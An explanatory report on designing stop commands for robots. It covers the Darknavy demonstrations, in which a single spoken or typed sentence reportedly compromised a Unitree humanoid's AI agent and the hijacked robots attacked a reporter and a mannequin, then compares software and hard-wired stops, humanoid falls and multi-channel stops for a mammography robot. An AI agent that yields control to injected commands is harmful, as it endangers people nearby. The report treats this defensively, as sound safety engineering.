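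Practice may also make people more likely to shout the right word. Workers who test the microphone and brakes by saying "stop" at the start of each shift are rehearsing the command. They should shout it, since that is closer to how they would say it in an emergency.

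## Humanoid robots that can be hijacked or fall when stopped

Recognising the word "stop" does not help if the robot's software no longer obeys the person who said it. In late 2025, researchers at Darknavy, a security company in Singapore and Shanghai, took over humanoid robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. Stopping a humanoid is also riskier than stopping a robot that stays upright without power, because a robot on two legs can fall when it loses power.

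### The Darknavy demonstrations

*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes how a reporter from Yicai, a Chinese business news outlet, watched Darknavy's Qu Shipei take over a robot in about a minute. The light on the robot's head turned from blue to red, and the robot stopped responding to its controller. It then rushed at the reporter on Qu's command, swinging its fist. The article does not mention speech as part of the takeover.

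The other demonstration took place at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai. The Fanatical Futurist blog post *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) reports that Qu and his colleague Xu Zikai took over a Unitree humanoid just by talking to its built-in AI agent, the program that turns spoken requests into actions. That robot reportedly took over a second one, which was not connected to the internet, in less than three minutes. A hijacked robot then walked up to a mannequin and punched it to the ground.

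This account is second-hand. GEEKCON (2025) lists a special award to Qu and Xu for remotely hijacking robots, but the entry does not mention speech. Darknavy itself organises the event. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* credits the story of the spoken takeover to Yicai, which makes it easy to confuse the two demonstrations. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* describes them separately.

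Better evidence that speech can be enough to hijack a robot comes from the researchers themselves. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, the summary of their talk at a hacker congress in December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao write that a single spoken or typed sentence compromised the AI agent on a Unitree humanoid and gave them full control of its software. By exploiting another flaw, they could take over any Unitree robot connected to the internet. The researchers put sales of one model, the G1, at more than 50,000, according to heise's *39C3*.

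Connecting a microphone to such an agent is therefore a security risk. A detector that recognises only "stop" is much safer, because the worst a stranger can do by talking to it is halt the robot.

### Unitree's response

According to heise, Unitree told the researchers that it could not fix one of the weaknesses, in the radio link to the robot's handheld controller, until the next hardware generation, so robots already sold will presumably remain vulnerable. The company does not seem to have responded publicly to the GEEKCon demonstration.

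On 29 September 2025, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes for security problems its users had found, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). But that statement came after other researchers published a different flaw, so it is not evidence that Unitree fixed what Darknavy found. Unitree also set up a security department in the second half of 2025. Qiao reports that its competitors Deep Robotics and EngineAI had not yet done so.

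In August 2026, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported two new flaws that each allow a full takeover of the G1 EDU. It was still unclear which software versions fixed them.

Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrate on physical safety, such as preventing collisions and falls, with fewer on cybersecurity or standards. Physical safety and cybersecurity are hard to separate for stop commands, because a hijacked robot may ignore them.

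### Three routes for a stop command

When the robot in the Yicai demonstration stopped responding to its controller, its owner presumably also lost any stop command on that controller. A stop that passes through the same software as ordinary commands fails when an attacker compromises that software.

A stop routed through an AI agent is the most exposed. It has the usual risks of misunderstandings and lost connections, and an attacker can also block it by taking over the agent.

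A separate local detector, like the one on the wheelchair-mounted arm, avoids these problems, but how much it helps against an attacker depends on where it runs. If it runs on the robot's main computer, someone with full control of that computer can switch it off. A detector with its own microphone and processor would keep working, but if it can only send a request to the main computer, a hijacked robot can still ignore it.

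A hard-wired circuit doesn't ask the software for anything. Pressing the button opens electrical contacts and the motors lose power.

| Problem | Stop through the AI agent | Separate detector that signals the main computer | Hard-wired button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker controls the AI agent only | Fails | Works | Works |
| Attacker controls the main computer | Fails | Probably fails | Works |
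| Internet connection drops | Fails if the agent runs in the cloud | Works | Works |
| Microphone dies | Fails | Fails | Works |
| User cannot reach the robot | Can work | Can work | Fails without a remote button |

A designer could combine the last two by letting the separate detector open the hard-wired circuit. The detector would still miss some words, but a hijacked main computer could not block the stop. This would suit an arm bolted to the floor if its brakes hold it up without power. It is much less suitable for a robot that needs power to stay upright.

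### Why a two-legged robot falls without power

An object stays upright by itself only while its centre of mass is above its support polygon, the area enclosed by its points of contact with the ground. A robot on four wheels has a large support polygon that hardly changes. A humanoid standing on one foot has only the area of that foot, and while it walks its centre of mass regularly moves outside the polygon. The humanoid stays up because its motors keep correcting its posture and it takes its next step in time.

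If the motors lose power, the robot stops correcting its balance and its joints may fold. Brakes that lock the joints don't reliably prevent a fall, because a robot that freezes mid-step falls over. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report from a study group of the engineering association IEEE, warns that designers must generally assume a locked pose is unstable.

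The humanoids in the report's survey of more than 160 models average 163 centimetres tall and 66 kilograms. If a rigid rod of that height tipped over from its base, its top would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second, or 25 kilometres per hour. A real robot would probably crumple and land more slowly, but it could still injure someone or trap a small child underneath.

Even with the power on, a robot can also fall if it stops too abruptly. In a simple model of walking, a robot moving at speed *v* with its centre of mass at height *h* can stop if it places its foot a distance *v* × √(*h*/*g*) ahead of its centre of mass, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At half a metre per second and a height of 70 centimetres, this distance is about 13 centimetres. If the stop command arrives while one leg is in the air, the robot therefore has to finish the step before it can stand still.

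### A stop that keeps the robot standing

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, an August 2026 study by Siemens researchers, treats a balanced standstill as the safe state. The researchers had a Unitree G1 EDU carry a one-inch cube between two points along a conveyor in a 3 by 1.5 metre workspace.

When someone pressed the emergency stop button or crossed the light curtain, a safety-rated controller beside the workspace sent a stop message over a wireless link. A program on the robot then commanded the walking software to bring the robot to a standing stop. The system had no contacts to cut power to the motors.

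The researchers tested the robot's automatic standstill after a lost connection by breaking the link in four ways, such as switching off the wireless access point, with three trials of each. The robot reached a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time and never fell. With only 12 trials, however, the true fall rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. The study doesn't report how often the robot fell when the button or light curtain triggered the stop, and it leaves the rate of false stops to later work.

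Most of the delay was the 0.3 to 1 second the robot took to stop walking. The light curtain responded in 11 milliseconds, and the wireless message normally took 30 to 39. A faster word detector would therefore help less here than on a robot arm. If somebody took 0.4 seconds to say "stop" and a detector took another 0.2, the robot could keep moving for about 1.6 seconds after the person started to speak. At half a metre per second, it would travel up to 80 centimetres.

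The delay also means people need to keep farther from the robot. The standard for positioning light curtains assumes a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, a person would cover about 1.76 metres during the study's worst-case response time of about 1.1 seconds, which is more than the width of the workspace. The distance has to be even larger if the robot can walk towards the person.

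The study compares this system with a Siemens example for ordinary machinery, in which two contactors (heavy-duty electrical switches) cut the power. That whole system has a calculated rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or about one in 15,500 years of continuous running. The researchers could not calculate a rate for the humanoid because nobody has established how often its balancing software fails. In addition, the program that receives the stop message runs on the robot's ordinary computer, which is not safety-rated.

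That computer is also a security problem. The flaws reported the same month affect the G1 EDU, and an attacker who fully controls the robot could probably make it ignore the stop message. The study's test of a broken wireless link does not cover this case, because the software on the robot was working properly throughout.

### False stops that cause falls

A false stop usually just delays a robot arm's work, but on a humanoid each one may also carry a small risk of a fall. The next table uses the three hypothetical detector settings from the section on robot arms and assumes one emergency per 1,000 hours and one fall per 100 stops.

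| Detection threshold | Missed stops in 1,000 hours | Falls caused by false stops in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.20 | 0.2 |
| Middle | 0.05 | 5 |
| Low | 0.01 | 50 |

If a fall is on average a tenth as bad as a missed stop, the high threshold is best, even though it misses one emergency command in five. If a fall is only a hundredth as bad, perhaps because people rarely stand near the robot, the middle threshold is best. The low threshold is worse than the middle one in both cases.

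Making the stop gentler would therefore do more good than adjusting the detector. If the robot fell once in 10,000 stops, the middle threshold would cause one fall in 20,000 hours. But even showing that the robot falls in at most 1 stop in 100 would take about 300 stops without a fall, and these would have to include stops in mid-step, with a load and on uneven floors.

### Cutting the power as a last resort

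The balanced standstill may fail on a hijacked robot because it depends on software the attacker may control. Cutting the power stops even a hijacked one but can make a healthy robot fall.

One possible compromise is to cut the power only if the robot doesn't stand still when told to. A small separate circuit, with its own motion sensor and no internet connection, would do this if the robot was still moving, say, two seconds after the stop command. A false spoken stop would then leave a working robot standing, while a hijacked robot that kept moving would fall, which is usually better than letting it continue to attack someone.

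The two-second limit is also a compromise. The slowest stop in the Siemens trials took 1.3 seconds, so a much shorter limit could topple robots that were about to stop safely. But a hijacked robot walking at one metre per second would cover two metres before losing power. The circuit would also need to distinguish a robot swaying to keep its balance from one still swinging its arms.

This arrangement would not suit every task. Prather and Keller expect future humanoids to help elderly people out of bed, and cutting the power then could drop the person or make the robot fall on them. A robot for that work would need a mechanical support that holds without power or a base that cannot tip over.

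### Standards for robots that balance

Prather and Keller's report suggests classifying what a robot does after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power into several levels. At level 0, the robot cuts power to everything. At level 1, it applies brakes, and at level 2, it curls up to make itself smaller and cover its dangerous parts. At level 3, it looks at its surroundings and moves to a safe state, and a more advanced version keeps enough power in its joints to do this even when the main supply fails. At level 4, it always moves so that a collapse would not endanger anyone nearby.

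The levels are examples for future committees, not requirements. A higher level generally makes a false stop less dangerous, but it also relies on more software. Level 4 would make cutting the power safe again as long as the robot behaved normally, but a hijacked robot might not keep its distance from people.

The classification treats speech separately, as one way for people to interact with a robot. Its stopping levels describe how the robot responds and would apply equally to a button or a spoken command.

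The report also argues that failures per hour is a poor measure of balance, because a robot can fall without any part breaking. It recommends measuring how often the robot succeeds at an action in given conditions instead. Missed commands need the same kind of measure, so anyone testing a humanoid's spoken stop would have to report both how often the robot recognises the command and how often it then stops without falling.

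Existing standards offer little help with robots that fall when stopped. Most were written for robots with a fixed or stable base. R15.08-1, the American standard for industrial mobile robots, does not exclude legged robots, but it covers only instability caused by a payload that is too heavy or too far from the base. ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, calls for designers to minimise the risk of overturning and refers them to stability tests for wheelchairs.

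A new ISO project, 25785-1, is meant to cover industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, including humanoids. In September 2025 it was still at an early stage, as an approved work item with a newly created working group. In August 2026, the Siemens study still found no dedicated safety standard for industrial humanoids. Even once finished, the new standard may not apply to humanoids in homes, because its scope is industrial.

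### What owners need to know

According to heise, owners normally control a G1 with an app or a gamepad-like radio controller. The Darknavy demonstrations give them good reason not to rely on either one as the only way to stop the robot.

Owners also need to know whether "stop" makes a humanoid stand still, sit down or go limp, because someone may be holding its arm or standing beside it on the stairs. The instructions should explain this for every control and cover what happens if the battery runs out or the connection drops. If the robot accepts a spoken stop, they should also state whether the command works without the internet and whether it passes through the AI agent.

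The instructions should also tell people what to do if the robot ignores a stop. It is dangerous to approach a 66-kilogram robot and press a button on its back while it is swinging its arms, so a household humanoid needs an independent stop that people can use from a distance.

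## A mammography robot with several ways to stop

MammoBot is a research robot whose two arms hold a patient in position for a breast X-ray. It is meant for people who can't hold the required posture, including many wheelchair users. Radiographers can't support them during the X-ray because of the radiation. The patient or the radiographer can stop the robot's arms by voice or through the control screen, and separate emergency stops disable the motors. Voice matters because the robot holds the patient's arms, which may leave no hand free for a button.

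In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) looked for dangers before the robot had been used on any patient. They worked with radiographers, robot engineers and people with experience of limited mobility to chart every action and decision in the examination. Using a method called SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), they considered what would happen if each item on the chart were omitted, occurred when it should not, came too early or too late, or had the wrong content. They listed causes and remedies for each case and rated the hazard from "annoyance" up to "high", which means a credible path to harming the patient.

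Their ratings for a request to stop were:

| What goes wrong | Result | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The robot does not recognise the request | The arms keep moving | High |
| The robot stops when nobody asked | The examination pauses and the patient may worry | Low |
| The robot responds too slowly | The arms move for longer than they should | High |
| Only some of the motors stop | Part of the robot keeps moving | High |

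Stefanakos and colleagues recommend giving people voice, screen and manual controls. At least one should be safety-rated, meaning engineers have shown that it very rarely fails dangerously. That control should also work independently of the user interface, so that a frozen screen can't block every stop.

Some of their remedies for false stops would make missed stops more common. They suggest ignoring words recognised with low confidence, and using a guarded button or one that must be pressed and held. These could make it harder for a patient with a weak voice or little strength to stop the robot. Since they rate a missed stop as high and a false one as low, the designer should accept quite a few false stops before adopting these remedies.

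The low rating also assumes that the arms keep supporting the patient after they halt. Elsewhere, the analysis rates removing support from a patient who still relies on it as a high hazard. Yet one new requirement is that the robot move to a "low-force, low-rigidity safe posture" after an interruption. If the arms softened immediately after a false stop, the patient could lose her balance. It would be safer for them to hold their position until the radiographer is supporting her.

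These ratings are expert judgments about a planned examination, and Stefanakos and colleagues report no error rates for the voice command. In a second analysis, of mistakes by patients and radiographers, they found that fear or difficulty communicating may keep a patient from reporting distress at all. They rate this as a high hazard too, and recommend a stop signal that takes little effort.

### What a second channel adds

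Suppose, for illustration, that the stop button is out of reach in 20% of emergencies and the robot misses 5% of spoken stops. If the two problems are unrelated, both ways of stopping fail in 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% of emergencies.

The two failures are often related, however, because someone who can't reach the button may also be too breathless to shout or too far from the microphone. If this raises the voice miss rate to 40% when the button fails, both fail in 0.20 × 0.40 = 8% of emergencies. That is still much better than 20% with the button alone, but it is eight times the rate in the first calculation.

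A test in which people stand beside the robot and say "stop" would find the 5% miss rate but not the 40%. To find the 40%, testers would have to measure the miss rate when people can't reach the button, for example when they are lying down or have something pressing on their chest.

Illness can also take away both speech and the use of the hands. *Independence in the Home* (2023) describes a man with quadriplegia who controlled a home robot through a wearable interface that relies on head and neck movement. A brainstem stroke had left him unable to speak, so a spoken stop would not help him unless someone else was in the room to say it.

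Equipment can also have shared causes of failure. *From Companion to Guardian* (Meng, Sandoval and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot dog built to watch over older adults at home. It halts when someone says "stop" or presses a HELP button, which also raises the alarm. Both go through the same program on a laptop, so a crash could disable them together. The team demonstrated the stop command on video but did not include it in their 130 logged trials.

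Engineers already allow for shared failures when they duplicate hardware. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes a cautious assumption that 10% of a part's dangerous failures also disable its duplicate. In the illustration, 40% of the emergencies that defeat the button also defeat the voice command.

### Buttons, gestures and touch

| Way to stop | Where it works | Main delay | Typical failure |
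|---|---|---|---|
| Button on the robot | Within arm's reach | Getting to it | Out of reach |
| Worn or wireless button | Within radio range | Finding and pressing it | Left on a table, flat battery |
| Hold-to-run control | Wherever the operator holds it | Letting go | Needs a hand the whole time |
| Contact sensing | Where the robot touches something | None on the person's side | Acts only after contact |
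| Gesture | In view of a camera, or with a worn sensor | Recognising the movement | Trapped or paralysed hand |
| Voice | Within range of a microphone | Saying and recognising the word | Noise, weak or missing voice |

Built-in stop buttons can be in awkward places. According to *Equanimity in HRI* (2026), the humanoid Pepper has its button on its back just below the neck, and TIAGo has one on its base. By contrast, while the feeding robot in *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) was working, the user could stop it by clicking anywhere in the browser window. That command went through software, but the robot also had a button that cut power to the motors.

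A worn button solves the problem of reach only if people use it. *Inability to get up after falling* followed people over 90, many of whom had an alarm pendant or a call bell. In 141 falls, the person was alone, could not get up and had an alarm, but in 113 of these (80%) they did not use it to call for help. *Fall incidents unraveled* analysed 26 filmed falls by three frail older people. An alarm call followed 14 of the falls, on average 70 seconds later. Calling for help is different from stopping a robot, and Meng and colleagues note that many people don't use the pendant because they don't want to burden others. That reason hardly applies to a robot, but confusion or an injured arm could also prevent someone from pressing a stop button.

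*OpenZilo* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a smart ring to compare voice and gesture commands for stopping a wheeled robot dog. Ten lab members either said "stop" in Mandarin or briefly moved the ring upwards. The robot halted for 47 of 50 spoken commands and 48 of 50 gestures, so the two were about equally reliable, but the gesture was faster. The time between the person's cue to stop the robot and the robot standing still was typically 1.24 seconds by gesture and 2.18 seconds by voice. At half a metre per second, the robot would travel 47 centimetres farther with the spoken command.

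But the two channels share the ring's battery and radio link. Ding and colleagues estimate that the battery lasts about 17 hours when only the motion sensor runs, but about 4 when the ring also sends live sound. A worker who relied on the ring for both channels would lose them halfway through a shift.

Contact sensing doesn't require the person to do anything. The feeding robot in *In-Mouth Robotic Bite Transfer with Visual and Haptic Sensing* (2022) aborted its movement when the force on its tip exceeded 3 newtons, a mild touch. *Design of a Breakaway Utensil Attachment for Enhanced Safety in Robot-Assisted Feeding* (Chang, Yow and colleagues, 2025) describes a part that snaps at about 65 newtons, roughly the weight of 6.6 kilograms. A robot could use both, since the breakaway part still works if the software or the force sensor fails. Neither limit would suit MammoBot, whose arms each need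 to carry 8 to 14 kilograms. It has to distinguish a dangerous force from the normal weight of the patient.

People also don't always speak when something goes wrong. *Somatic Safety* (Benford, Caleb-Solly and colleagues, 2025) describes a dance workshop where a robot arm replayed the wrong recording and moved towards a dancer who was leaning back on cushions. For about ten seconds, people glanced at each other, shifted position and made worried noises, but nobody spoke. A colleague whose job was to watch the robot pressed the emergency stop as the arm came close to the dancer's thigh, though she was unsure afterwards whether she had pressed it properly. A word detector would have had nothing to detect until it was too late, but the watcher could act on what she saw.

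### Stopping when the signal disappears

A wireless stop button can be designed so that losing its signal also stops the robot. Fabian, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Athena*, built one for a tracked rescue robot, with parts costing less than €90. The handheld unit keeps sending messages over three kinds of radio link. If the robot receives nothing on any of them for 300 milliseconds, it cuts power to the motors. A flat battery in the handheld unit, a broken transmitter or an operator who walks out of range therefore stops the robot. At its top speed of 1.5 metres per second, the robot would travel 45 centimetres before the power went off.

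Fabian and colleagues switched the stop state 1,000 times in each of five situations. They timed how long the power took to come back on, because this was easier to measure precisely and the messages take equally long in both directions.

| Situation | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Clear view, 12 metres | 8 ms | 29 ms |
| Behind a pillar, 3 metres | 8 ms | 113 ms |
| Through a glass door, 12 metres | 8 ms | 62 ms |
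| Through a stone wall, 12 metres | 33 ms | 128 ms |
| Clear view, slowest radio link only | 249 ms | 268 ms |

Industrial equipment has similar response times. In *Measurements of the Safety Function Response Time* (2024), a test installation with a private 5G network carried out more than 99% of stops in under 99 milliseconds, and the slowest took 113.5 milliseconds. Even the slowest of these links is fast compared with the time a person needs to notice the danger and press the button.

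Without such a rule, a lost connection can be dangerous. In *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024), a robot went out of range just before a stop command reached it, and its motor controller kept following the last command. The researchers then made the controller shut down the motors after one second without a signal. Their operators also had to hold a button to keep the robot moving, so letting go stopped it.

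Speech can't fail safe in this way because silence is normal. The robot can't distinguish a user who is silent because they are happy with what it is doing from one whose shout doesn't reach the microphone. Regular messages from the microphone's processor would reveal a cut cable or a crashed program, and the self-tests described earlier would reveal a covered microphone. But neither check can show that the robot would detect a particular user's shout, given the noise in the room and how much breath the user has.

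A designer could instead let the robot move only while the user hums. That might work for bringing a spoon the last few centimetres to the mouth, but users can't hum through an hour of work, and the robot might mistake a fan's noise for humming and keep moving.

Silence is more useful when the robot has paused for an answer. Stefanakos and colleagues want the patient's agreement, where possible, before each X-ray and each large movement, so a patient who doesn't answer isn't moved. The robot dog asks "Are you okay?" when it detects signs of a fall, and raises the alarm if it gets no answer within 20 to 60 seconds. A reply that is missing or unheard therefore leads to help, though a sleeping person could cause a false alarm and the wait is far too long for stopping an arm.

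### A home and a factory cell

A sensible arrangement for a wheelchair user with a robot arm at home starts with an arm that moves slowly near the face and stops at a light touch. The user gets a switch for whatever part of the body they control best, such as the chin, wired directly to the arm's stop circuit. A caregiver carries a wireless stop button. If the arm stops when it loses the button's signal, it will also stop whenever the caregiver goes out, so the caregiver needs a deliberate way to sign off before leaving. After any stop, the arm holds its position so that it doesn't drop a hot drink on the user.

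The last way to stop the robot is a local detector for the word "stop", which accepts anyone's voice. The user can say "stop" if the chin switch has slipped out of place, and a visitor without a button can stop the arm from across the room. If the user can't speak, only visitors can use the detector.

In a factory cell, a fence and a light curtain should halt the robot before anyone gets near it. Wired emergency stop buttons belong inside and outside the fence. Anyone who must work beside the moving robot carries an enabling switch, which stops the robot if they let go or squeeze hard, even if they are too frightened to speak.

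The voice stop is mainly for a worker who is already trapped and has no free hand. The microphones should therefore be close to the places where the robot could pin someone. The voice detector should have its own processor and open the same circuit as the stop buttons.

Voice adds more when the other safeguards miss more emergencies. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the light curtain handles 990 of 1,000 emergencies in the factory, and that contact sensing handles 500 of 1,000 in the home. The button or switch is unusable in 20% of the rest, and voice works in 60% of those cases. Voice then makes the difference in about 1 emergency in the factory and 60 in the home. The factory therefore has less reason to accept frequent false stops, unless its robot is so powerful that someone would probably die in the one emergency where voice makes the difference.
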